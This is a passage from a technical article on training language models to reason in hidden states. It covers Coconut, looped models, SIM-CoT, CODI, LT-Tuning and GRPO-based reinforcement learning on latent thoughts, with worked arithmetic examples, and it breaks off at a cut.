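# Limits on internalised reasoning in language models: training stability, reward fidelity and transfer

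## What an internalised reasoning policy is

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Such models usually do better on problems with several steps when they write out the steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This is slow because every token requires a full run through the network, and many tokens do little except keep the sentences grammatical. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore trained models to carry out the steps in their hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes to produce each token, and to write only the answer. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces how the idea has spread from reasoning to planning, perception, memory and communication between models. The training is difficult, and its results on mathematics have mostly stayed below those of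 written reasoning.

### One problem, worked three ways

A runner sprints 60 metres three times in a session and trains three times a week. How many metres does she sprint in a week? There are two short ways to reach the answer of 540. A solver can first calculate either the distance per session (3 × 60 = 180, then 3 × 180 = 540) or the number of sprints per week (3 × 3 = 9, then 9 × 60 = 540).

A model with an *explicit chain of thought* writes "3 × 60 = 180", then "3 × 180 = 540", then the answer. For each token the network turns the text so far into vectors, called embeddings, and passes them through a stack of layers. The result at the latest position t is a final vector hₜ, the last hidden state. A matrix W converts hₜ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

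p(next token) = softmax(W hₜ)

The decoding program picks one token, and the embedding of that token becomes the next input. What passes from step to step is thus a single choice. The embedding of "180" carries no trace of how close "9" came to winning. (Later positions can also look back, through the attention mechanism, at vectors computed earlier. That holds for all three designs.)

A *continuous-thought model* skips the choice. The best-known example is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built on GPT-2. After the question comes a marker token that switches the model into latent mode. From there the last hidden state goes straight back in as the next input, so that the inputs run

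e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₂, …

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and xᵢ is the opening marker. Each vector fed back in this way is a latent thought. After a fixed number of them a closing marker restores normal text, and the model writes "540". What passes from step to step is the whole vector, 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. Coconut never needs to turn a latent thought into a word, but an experimenter can still multiply it by W and see which tokens score highest. Hao and colleagues did so for a problem with exactly the runner's arithmetic, 3 × 3 × 60, and the first latent thought decoded to "180" and "9", the opening results of both routes. That is one illustrative case, not a measurement.

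Some continuous-thought models instead feed back an average of word embeddings weighted by their probabilities, as described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). If the softmax gives "180" a probability of 0.6 and "9" a probability of 0.4, the next input is 0.6·e(180) + 0.4·e(9). This average stays close to the embeddings the model already takes as input.

A *looped model* adds nothing to the sequence and instead repeats some of its layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, in which an input block runs once, a core block runs r times with the same weights, and an output block turns the final state into token probabilities. On the runner's problem, the hidden state at every position passes through the core repeatedly, s₁ → s₂ → … → sᵣ, before the model emits "540". Geiping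 and colleagues trained the 3.5-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens and found that extra loops raised its scores on reasoning benchmarks, up to a computing load equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Looping saves tokens but not computation, because every loop is another full pass through the shared block (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026).

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether Huginn's state holds intermediate results in sequence on arithmetic tasks, such as 180 after a few loops and 540 after a few more. It found little evidence of such a sequence but did not rule it out. Looping also does not remove written reasoning. Raschka, who writes on model architectures, notes that it adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and a model can loop before every token of a long written chain. The distinction matters in practice, since according to Fortune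 (2026), OpenAI researchers say they have limited the use of looping in the company's Astra model.

### The definition and its borders

In reinforcement learning a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the policy is the model itself, πθ, where θ stands for its weights. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this notation for both ways of reasoning. With x for the question and a for the answer, explicit reasoning is

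y₁…y_T ~ πθ(· | x), then a ~ πθ(· | x, y₁…y_T)

where the y's are written steps and "~" means "drawn from". Implicit reasoning has the same form, with hidden states h₁…h_L in place of the y's. An *internalised reasoning policy* is a trained policy of this second form, a learned way of solving problems whose intermediate steps run in the model's weights and hidden states and not in text.

The notation is loose in one respect, because Coconut samples nothing while it is in latent mode. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes Coconut's latent steps as hₖ = fθ(hₖ₋₁), a fixed function, so the same question always produces the same latent steps. Only the words of the answer are sampled. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same problem, but here the attempts all have the same latent steps.

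*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports that GPT-2 Small, a network of 12 layers and 117 million parameters, was trained to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps and got 99% of the test problems right. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such pairs and the training set held 808,000 examples. Results on word problems are harder to interpret, because the problems resemble one another and a model may pick up a pattern that stops well short of reasoning. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether latent-reasoning models reason or exploit correlations between inputs and outputs.

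Hidden computation alone does not meet the definition either, since every language model computes in its layers before each token. Deng and colleagues trained one GPT-2 Small on nine-digit multiplication with only questions and answers, and it scored 0%. They trained another by showing it written steps and then taking them away. At test time the two models have the same architecture, do the same amount of work and run at the same speed, so the difference in their results comes from the weights they learned. Huginn is a borderline case. Its training needed no special reasoning data, and it has an internalised reasoning policy only if its loops carry the steps of a solution.

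Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy that reasons in text, and in much of the best-known work it does. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes how training on checkable answers leads models to write longer chains of thought. Such training may score only the final answer, but the model still writes out its steps. "Internalised" describes where the steps run and "reinforcement-learned" describes how the policy was trained, and a model can be either without the other.

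### From deleted steps to latent thoughts

The term "implicit chain of thought" dates from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), in which Deng and other colleagues trained one network to predict the hidden states of a second network that wrote its steps out. The 2024 method of Deng, Choi and Shieber needs no second network. For 12 × 34 the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360, with the digits in reverse order (8 4 + 0 6 3), and then the answer. Training then deletes these six tokens from the front, one after another, and continues on what remains. If s tokens have gone out of m, the quantity to minimise is

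−log Pθ(y, z₁₊ₛ…z_m | x)

where z stands for the written steps and y for the answer. Once s reaches m, only question and answer are left. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B reached 51% in this way, against 38% for the same model trained on answers alone and 68% with written steps.

Coconut, which followed in December 2024, took over the staged deletion and put latent thoughts in the gap. This schedule is its *curriculum*. In stage k the first k written steps give way to k × c latent thoughts, where c is a setting the experimenter chooses. With c = 1 the runner's problem passes through these stages:

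| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | "3 × 60 = 180", "3 × 180 = 540", answer |
| 1 | one latent thought, "3 × 180 = 540", answer |
| 2 | two latent thoughts, answer |

The training loss covers only the text after the latent thoughts, so no target requires the first thought to equal "180". But a thought that carries 180 makes the next written step easier to predict, and because the feedback loop is differentiable, the training signal can push the vector towards carrying it. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective trains the thoughts to help with later steps, not to compress the deleted one. The model can therefore learn a better representation than the human one, but it can also undergo latent collapse, in which the thoughts become nearly identical and carry little information. Training is also slow, because n latent thoughts require n + 1 sequential passes through the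 network.

GPT-2 needed the curriculum to learn what to put in the vectors it passed forward. It solved 34.1% of GSM8K with the curriculum but only 14.4% with the same feedback mechanism and no curriculum, slightly below the 16.5% of a model trained on questions and answers alone.

Internalised reasoning was attractive partly because it used fewer tokens and less time than written reasoning. On GSM8K, Coconut generated 8.2 tokens per problem and took 0.09 seconds, compared with 25 tokens and 0.26 seconds for the written chain, although the written chain was more accurate at 42.9%. On nine-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues measured an elevenfold speed-up over written steps with almost no loss of accuracy. Coconut's accuracy advantage over answering directly shrank on larger models, and was 5.7 percentage points on Llama 3.2-3B and 1.4 on Llama 3-8B. Hao and colleagues suspect that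 heavy pretraining on text makes the switch to internalised reasoning harder.

A bolder claim is that one vector can hold several candidate steps at once. Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver must find a path through a network of invented categories, and Coconut beat written reasoning. In one puzzle, four categories were possible next steps. When the researchers forced the model back into text after a single latent thought, it gave the four candidates probabilities of 0.33, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.01. After a second thought, it put most of the probability on one category. Hao and colleagues read this as breadth-first search, which follows several branches side by side. The spread alone is weak evidence for this, because any language model spreads probability over several tokens before it outputs one. They claim more than that: the alternatives survive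 into the next step, when a written chain would already have committed to one.

### Reward, advantage and GRPO

Both methods so far train the model to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning does not use these solutions. Instead, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and training shifts the policy towards attempts with higher rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a simple checking function computes the reward instead of a trained scoring model. For the runner's problem, the function returns 1 if the final answer is 540 and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward* because it depends only on the final answer. The full objective also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with.

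A common choice of algorithm is *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO lets the model try the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

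Suppose four attempts at the runner's problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct attempt and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. The correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt and lowers it for those in the other three, in proportion to these numbers. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four gives 1.5 and −0.5.

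When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group is right, the formula gives each right attempt an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65, while a success in a group that is half right has an advantage of only 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. When all attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

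The usual measure of success is *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt is correct. Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, estimate it from four attempts per problem with the general formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems. Here n is the number of attempts, c the number of correct ones (not Coconut's setting of the same letter), and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For k = 1 this is just c/n. The runner's group scores 0.25 on pass@1 and 1 on pass@4, since one success in four tries is enough for the latter.

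### Three ways for the gains to fail

Training can break down, so that its objective stops improving or the outcome depends on the random seed. The reward can rise while the reasoning gets no better, because a checker that uses only the final answer, "540", gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to flawed reasoning that happens to reach it. Even when the reasoning does improve on the training problems, it can fail on longer problems or on other kinds of task.

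We can tell these failures apart by asking whether training raised the reward, whether the higher reward reflected better reasoning, and whether the improvement carried over to different problems. Suppose a model has learned to multiply all the numbers in the question together. It answers 540 for the runner and earns full reward, so training succeeded in raising the reward. If she skips one session that week, the right answer is 360 but the model still answers 540, which shows that the reward was measuring the wrong thing. A different model might handle the skipped session correctly but fail on a problem with eight steps, because its sound reasoning on the shorter problem did not transfer to the longer one.

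## Why supervised training of hidden reasoning collapses

Training has *optimisation stability* if it keeps improving its objective, without collapsing or diverging, across random seeds and small changes of settings. The seed determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. Training is unstable if one seed yields a working model and another a useless one, or if accuracy plunges when the model has five latent thoughts instead of four.

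Stable training can also end in a poor solution. The model that multiplies all the numbers in the runner's question could learn that habit on every seed, with a loss that falls steadily and then levels off. A finished model can also behave erratically, for instance by giving different answers to the same question because the decoding program samples its words. This is not unstable training, because the weights no longer change. Repeating the training with several seeds distinguishes unstable training, which produces a mixture of good and bad models, from stable training that reaches the same poor solution every time.

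### What the loss leaves open

Once K latent thoughts z₁…z_K have replaced all the written steps, Coconut's loss covers only the answer:

−Σₜ log pθ(aₜ | x, z₁…z_K, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and the a's are the tokens of the answer. For the runner, a first thought that encodes 180 and one that encodes nothing have the same loss if "540" comes out equally probable after both. No term keeps z₁ and z₂ apart either.

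The training signal for an early thought also has to come from further and further away. In stage 1 of the runner's curriculum, the written step "3 × 180 = 540" still follows the first thought and guides it. In stage 2 that step is gone, and the correction has to travel back from the answer. Some of it reaches z₁ directly, because the answer tokens can look back at z₁ through attention. The rest passes through the later thoughts. With two thoughts the gradient, which tells the training program how to change z₁, is

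dL/dz₁ = ∂L/∂z₁ + (∂L/∂z₂)(∂z₂/∂z₁)

With five thoughts, the longest path has four factors like the last one. If each of them halves the signal, a sixteenth of it arrives, and if each doubles it, the signal arrives sixteen times too strong. (The real factors are matrices, which can shrink a signal in one direction and stretch it in another.)

Meanwhile, the inputs keep changing. A model that has learned to continue from "3 × 60 = 180" receives a vector in its place at the next stage. That vector is a last hidden state, which is used to produce word scores when multiplied by W, but the first layer learned in pretraining to receive word embeddings. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, call this a distribution mismatch and regard it as a main source of instability. Skipping the stages doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-2 did far worse on GSM8K without the curriculum than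 with it.

### The fifth latent thought

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, trained Coconut with increasing numbers of latent thoughts on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K with about 385,000 problems, whose solutions are bare expressions such as "12 × 3 = 36". Every three epochs (passes through the training data), they replaced one more expression with a latent thought made up of two vectors, and they trained for 15 more epochs after the last replacement. Accuracy generally rose from one latent thought to four, but with five it fell as low as 12.5%, below the 19.1% that GPT-2 reached in the same study after training on questions and answers alone.

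To see what had gone wrong, Wei and colleagues multiplied the latent vectors by W and read off the eight highest-scoring tokens for each. In a working model the tokens included both numbers and operators such as + and −. In the failed model they were nearly all numbers. For the runner that would mean vectors that carry 3 and 60 but not whether to multiply or add them. (The study's account of the milder cases is less clear. Wei and colleagues describe a general decline in answer accuracy from one latent thought to five when they break the results down by numbers and operators, although they report a rise up to four for the training runs. Both accounts have the sharp drop at five.)

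They also measured how far apart the vectors were, using the mean distance over all pairs:

Dist = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

A second measure was the mean distance from the latent vectors to the average of all word embeddings, the "vocabulary centre".

| Model | Distance between latent vectors | Distance to vocabulary centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent thought | 20.30 | 36.20 |
| 2 latent thoughts | 23.46 | 28.82 |
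| 4 latent thoughts | 27.56 | 27.83 |
| 5 latent thoughts, normal | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5 latent thoughts, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| 5 latent thoughts with SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

In the failed model, the distance between vectors is 15% of its normal value. This is latent collapse within a single problem, where the thought that should hold the first step is almost the same as the thought that should hold the second. The distance to the vocabulary centre is a less reliable sign of failure, because it was also high in the model with one latent thought, which did not fail.

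The two rows for five latent thoughts also fit the definition of instability, because the same number of thoughts led to a healthy model in one case and a collapsed one in the other. It is harder to say how often each outcome occurs, since Wei and colleagues write only that training "sometimes" collapses.

### A target for every step

SIM-CoT, short for Supervised Implicit Chain-of-Thought, gives each latent thought a target of its own. During training a second network, the step decoder, receives the thought zₖ and has to write out the k-th step of the worked solution. It has the same architecture as the main model. Its loss is

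L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log pφ(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁…yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

where yₖ,ₜ is the t-th token of step k and φ stands for the decoder's weights. The full objective is a weighted sum of this and the usual loss on the answer. After training the experimenter throws the decoder away, so the finished model runs as fast as Coconut.

For the runner, the decoder must produce "3 × 60 = 180" from z₁ and "3 × 180 = 540" from z₂. Its only inputs at each step are that step's thought and the words of the step so far. If the two thoughts have collapsed into the same vector, the decoder must give "60" the same probability p after "3 ×" in both steps, which leaves at most 1 − p for "180" in the second. The combined loss on these two numbers is lowest at p = ½, where it is 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39. With two distinct thoughts, the loss can approach zero. Collapse now raises the loss, and the gradient from each step reaches its thought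 directly, without passing through later thoughts.

This addition raised Coconut's accuracy on the GSM8K-Aug test problems from 36.6% to 44.8% on GPT-2, above the 42.7% scored by a model that wrote its steps out. On Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 42.2%. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of latent thoughts to eight, accuracy kept improving, whereas plain Coconut collapsed.

The collapse disappears when step targets are added, which is better evidence about its cause than the distances alone, since those could be a by-product of a failure that began elsewhere. However, the comparison across numbers of thoughts uses the best result for each setting. That is fair for showing what a method can achieve, but judging stability also requires the bad runs. Results are also sensitive to the choice of decoder. On Llama 3.2 1B with CODI, another method of training latent thoughts, a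 1-billion-parameter decoder raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, while decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders represent words differently from the small model they were meant to help train.

### Distillation from a written chain

CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues published in 2025, is the other main remedy. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *N-GRPO*, name it alongside SIM-CoT as a way of stabilising latent training. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce something that another model, the teacher, computes. In CODI a single network plays both parts. As teacher it works through a problem with a written chain, and as student it works through the same problem with latent thoughts. In simplified form the student's loss is

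L = L_answer + γ · distance(student's hidden states, teacher's hidden states)

where γ sets the weight of the second term. On the runner's problem, the student must give "540" a high probability and also arrive at hidden states like those that the teacher reaches with "3 × 60 = 180" and "3 × 180 = 540" in view. That is a much richer target than one number. Coconut's gradual replacement of steps also disappears, and with it the repeated change of inputs. What CODI leaves open is which thought should hold which step.

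The results of Wei and colleagues on GSM8K-Aug allow a comparison (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Answers only | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | – | – | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | – | – | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

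CODI alone gains more over Coconut on the 1-billion-parameter Llama than on GPT-2. Adding the step decoder to CODI brings little further gain, with 0.6 points on GPT-2 (the introduction to *SIM-CoT* gives 4.3, which the results do not support) and between 1.5 and 3.4 on the Llama models. This would be expected if both methods correct the same deficiency. On the two largest models, hidden reasoning still scores more than seven points below written reasoning, so collapse cannot be the whole reason for the gap.

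CODI's success also depends heavily on the training setup. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ImgCoT*, trained it on the original GSM8K, which has 8,500 problems, using another team's implementation. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 23.3%, against 60.8% for the base model in the table above, and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.5%. The amount of data, the code and the training settings all differ between the two studies, so the gap between the Llama scores cannot be attributed to any one of them. Learning rates also vary widely. Wei and colleagues used 0.003 for CODI on GPT-2 but 0.0001 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which they attribute to the greater sensitivity of large models.

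### Thoughts of the wrong kind

Step targets and distillation tell the model what its thoughts should contain. Latent Thoughts Tuning, or LT-Tuning, changes what the model feeds back. Liu and colleagues mix the hidden state h with a weighted average of word embeddings, e_pred:

z = α · h + (1 − α) · e_pred

They set α to 0.6. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for "180" and 0.4 for "9", the next input is 0.6·h + 0.24·e(180) + 0.16·e(9). The hidden state carries the context, and the embeddings bring the input closer to what the first layer normally receives.

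A short proof makes the pull precise. Let M be the set of all weighted averages of word embeddings. The vector e_pred lies in M by construction. Take the point of M nearest to h and mix it with e_pred in the same proportions. The result is again in M, and its distance from z is α times the distance from h to M. Hence

dist(z, M) ≤ α · dist(h, M)

and with α = 0.6 at least 40% of the mismatch goes away. The inequality is about how familiar an input looks, however, and leaves open whether the thoughts for different problems stay different.

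Liu and colleagues looked for collapse across problems by plotting a model's latent thoughts. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on twenty problems, with six latent thoughts placed before each, and projected the vectors onto three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Under Coconut, the points for different problems had almost merged after two steps. They merged later under LT-Tuning without the mixing, and were still spread out at the sixth step under the full method. This symptom differs from the collapse across steps that Wei and colleagues measured, because a model's first and second thoughts could be well separated from each other but the same for every question. The plot covers few problems and has no numerical score, and a three-dimensional projection can hide differences along other directions.

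Liu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and measured average accuracy over four sets of arithmetic word problems. Coconut scored 50.3% on Llama 3.2 3B, about the same as written reasoning, but only 41.5% on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, where written reasoning scored 61.7%. LT-Tuning scored 52.4% on the 3B model and 68.8% on the 8B model. Without the mixing, its accuracy fell by 8.0 points on the 3B model and by 23.5 points, to 45.3%, on the 8B model. A version of the 8B model with empty placeholder tokens in place of the latent thoughts scored 61.6%, so using raw hidden states on that model was worse than using no latent thoughts.

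Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sizes to the embeddings. The smaller model uses the same weights for the matrix W and the input embedding table, which makes its hidden states fairly compatible with its inputs, while the 8B model uses separate weights. But the two models also differ in size, learning rate, batch size and number of training epochs, and the experiment does not vary these one at a time. Their theory also predicts that a larger mismatch calls for a smaller α, but they did not test this directly because they used 0.6 for all three of their model sizes.

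LT-Tuning also has an advantage unrelated to mixing. It inserts latent thoughts only where the model is unsure of the next word, and the model writes out its steps between them. The 8B model wrote an average of 167.5 text tokens per problem, against 220.7 for ordinary written reasoning. Supervised words therefore closely follow each latent thought, whereas Coconut's thoughts lose these nearby words in the later stages of the curriculum. The results show that mixing helps when reasoning is partly written, but they are weaker evidence about a model that writes no text before the answer.

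### Collapse in spite of a target

Missing targets cannot be the only cause of collapse, because models trained with targets can collapse too. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse in models that reason about images. These models produce latent thoughts that are supposed to represent an intermediate picture, such as a rotated object. A vision network computes the correct vectors, called *oracle latents*, from the real intermediate picture, and the training loss includes the distance between these vectors and the model's own latent thoughts.

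For the decisive test, Viveiros and colleagues built puzzles from shapes like those in the game Tetris. The model sees a shape and a rotated copy, and has to choose which of four pictures shows a third shape after the same rotation. The oracle latents encode the correctly rotated third shape. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model called LanteRn on 4,000 puzzles and tested it on 400:

| What the model received as latent thoughts | Accuracy |
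|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 0.86 |
| Its own predictions | 0.33 |
| Latents from an unrelated puzzle | 0.30 |
| Random noise | 0.26 |
| Chance | 0.25 |

A second model, trained with empty placeholder tokens instead of latent thoughts, scored 0.34. LanteRn had therefore learned to use good latent thoughts but not to produce them. The average cosine similarity between its predictions was 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When Viveiros and colleagues ranked all the oracle latents by similarity to each prediction, the right one was among the top ten in 2.2% of cases, slightly below the 2.4% expected by chance.

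One reason is that training differs from use. LanteRn is trained to predict each latent from the correct earlier ones, but in use it has to build on its own predictions, so errors can accumulate. Viveiros and colleagues measured this on LVR, a related model, by supplying the first few oracle latents and letting the model continue. The effect was small but real: the seventh prediction's similarity to its oracle latent rose from 0.430 with no oracle latents supplied to 0.478 with six. The first prediction, which earlier errors cannot affect, had a similarity of only 0.484.

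The loss may explain part of the rest. LanteRn's training on the puzzles used squared error, which is minimised by predicting the average of all the targets that seem possible. If the model cannot distinguish cases where the target is (1, 0) from cases where it is (0, 1), its best output is (0.5, 0.5) in both. A model that cannot predict the target for most puzzles would therefore produce nearly the same vector for all of them. The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. SIM-CoT's decoder is less prone to the problem because it scores words, and a vector that blends two steps scores poorly against the words of either.

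This comparison involves latent images rather than latent arithmetic, so the size of the gap may not carry over to text. It does show that providing a target is not enough when the model cannot match it.

### Too many thoughts for the data

Chen and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation. Their method, ImgCoT, draws each written solution as a picture, with a box around every step and arrows between the boxes, and compresses the picture into a few latent tokens. It then trains a language model to produce these tokens before the answer. As the researchers increased the number of latent tokens, accuracy first rose and then fell, much as it had for Coconut.

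Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the model underfits, meaning it never learns its training task well enough. ImgCoT chooses each token from a list of 4,096, so eight tokens allow 4,096⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ combinations and sixteen allow about 6 × 10⁵⁷, while the number of training examples stays the same. Chen and colleagues also take it as support that models with many latent tokens often produced corrupted or incoherent output. This is weak evidence, because a collapsed model might do the same.

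The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the data are too few, more data should move the peak towards larger numbers of tokens. Chen and colleagues leave that experiment for later work. If targets are missing, adding step targets should help even when the data stay the same, as it did in the SIM-CoT experiments. Underfitting also does not easily explain why the two five-thought models in that study performed differently, because both would have had the same shortage of data. The case for missing targets is therefore stronger for Coconut. ImgCoT, however, already has a target for every latent token, so missing targets cannot explain its decline, and underfitting remains a reasonable guess.

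### The cost of borrowing from text

Latent thoughts were appealing partly because they did not have to copy human steps and might improve on them. SIM-CoT and CODI return to using the written chain as a guide, which may lose some of that advantage. In the runner's problem, an unsupervised first thought could hold both 180 and 9, but SIM-CoT trains it to yield "3 × 60 = 180" because that is the step in the worked solution.

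Chen and colleagues make a version of this objection to text targets in general. They argue that a latent token that must reproduce a written solution uses its capacity on word choice and grammar instead of the structure of the reasoning. They compared ImgCoT, which reconstructs a picture of the written solution, with a version that differed only in reconstructing the text. On GSM8K, the picture version scored 9.2% and the text version 8.3% on the smallest model; on Llama 3.2 3B, they scored 56.8% and 49.3%. This is some evidence that the form of the target matters. But the picture still shows the same written solution, so ImgCoT doesn't have to reproduce the chain's grammar but does keep its steps and their order.

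The complaint about grammar applies less to SIM-CoT, because GSM8K-Aug has already reduced the solutions to bare expressions. The complaint about a single route is more serious, but the step decoder requires only that the written step be recoverable from the thought. A vector of several hundred numbers can encode both "3 × 60 = 180" and the 9 from the other route, although the step loss does nothing to encourage the second. Coconut's weaker supervision allows better thoughts but also empty ones, and on the arithmetic problems tested so far, the empty ones hurt it more than the better ones helped. On GPT-2, SIM-CoT also beat written reasoning, while Coconut did not.

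## Why reinforcement learning is harder when the steps are vectors

Step targets and distillation keep latent thoughts distinct from one another by supervising them with a written solution. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a written solution, because the reward depends on the answer and the model is free to find its own way there. But to learn from rewards, GRPO needs the probability of each step in an attempt, and a latent thought usually doesn't have one.

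### The probability of a step

GRPO makes several updates from one batch of attempts. After the first update the weights are no longer the ones that produced the attempts, so the training program compares the two versions of the model. For every token it computes the ratio

ρ = πθ(token | text so far) / πθ_old(token | text so far)

where θ_old stands for the weights that generated the attempt. It then maximises

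min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

averaged over tokens and attempts, where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ within the given range. The one correct attempt in the runner's group of four had an advantage of 1.73. Suppose it began with "180", to which the old weights gave a probability of 0.5. An update that raises this to 0.55 makes the ratio 1.1 and the term 1.90. With ε = 0.2 the term stops growing at 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, so nothing is gained by pushing the probability above 0.6.

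None of this works for a latent thought in Coconut, which is a fixed function of the question and the earlier thoughts. The old weights produce one vector with probability 1. After any update, the function produces a slightly different vector, so the old one's probability drops to 0. The ratio is then 0 whether the change is small or large, helpful or harmful, so it can't guide training.

The latent thoughts still receive some training signal, because the answer's words have probabilities and the gradient can flow from them back into the thoughts. But all attempts at a problem share the same latent thoughts, so comparing their rewards cannot identify a better line of thought. Özeren and Assenmacher found no gain from applying GRPO to a Coconut-style model. Looped models do not have this problem, since their only random choices are words, but reinforcement learning was also unsuccessful on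 the looped model Ouro.

### Noise with a known distribution

One way to give a thought a probability density is to add random noise to it. Any exact vector still has probability zero, but a ratio of densities can replace ρ.

Butt and other researchers developed an early method for reinforcement learning on vector steps, which *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own. They added Gaussian noise to a weighted mix of token embeddings, s, and fed the noisy vector ŝ into the next step. The log density of ŝ is −‖ŝ − s‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, where σ is the size of the noise. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so many different mixes give the same vector. Even if a noisy vector leads to a right answer, the formula therefore can't be used to work out which tokens should be made more probable. On Llama 3.2 3B, this method reached 41.3% on MATH-500,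 a set of competition problems, while GRPO on written reasoning reached 48.3%.

SofT-GRPO adds the noise earlier, to the log-probabilities of the tokens:

gᵢ = log pᵢ + ξᵢ

yᵢ = exp(gᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ/τ)

z = Σᵢ yᵢ · e(i)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, z is the latent thought and τ is a temperature. The noise ξ = −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, follows the Gumbel distribution. Under this noise, token i has the highest noisy score with probability pᵢ, as in ordinary sampling.

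With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for "180" and 0.4 for "9", noise values of −0.2 and 0.9 give noisy scores of −0.71 and −0.02. At τ = 0.1, the value Zheng and colleagues used, "9" gets a weight of 0.999 and "180" gets 0.001, so the thought is very nearly a single word. Over many draws, one of these two candidates takes more than 90% of the weight about nine times out of ten.

The noise supplies the missing density. Writing Δᵢ = gᵢ − log pᵢ for the gap between the recorded noisy score and the model's current log-probability, the log density of the step is

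Σᵢ (−Δᵢ − exp(−Δᵢ))

In the example, this sum is −2.33 under the old weights. If an update moves both probabilities to 0.5, the sum becomes −2.19, so ρ = exp(0.14) ≈ 1.15. If the attempt had earned a positive advantage, training would favour this shift towards "9".

Zheng and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with GRPO on written reasoning, SofT-GRPO raised pass@1 by 0.13 points on average and pass@32 by 2.19 points. Replacing its Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise lowered pass@1 by 7.6 points on the smallest model. Reinforcement learning on mixed embeddings is therefore possible, but at the temperature used it stays close to sampling words. The chains of thought are also roughly as long as written ones.

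### A density for every thought

A Gaussian can also describe the thought itself. In *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every number in the next thought, which is then drawn at random from that distribution. After each thought, the model has some probability of stopping.

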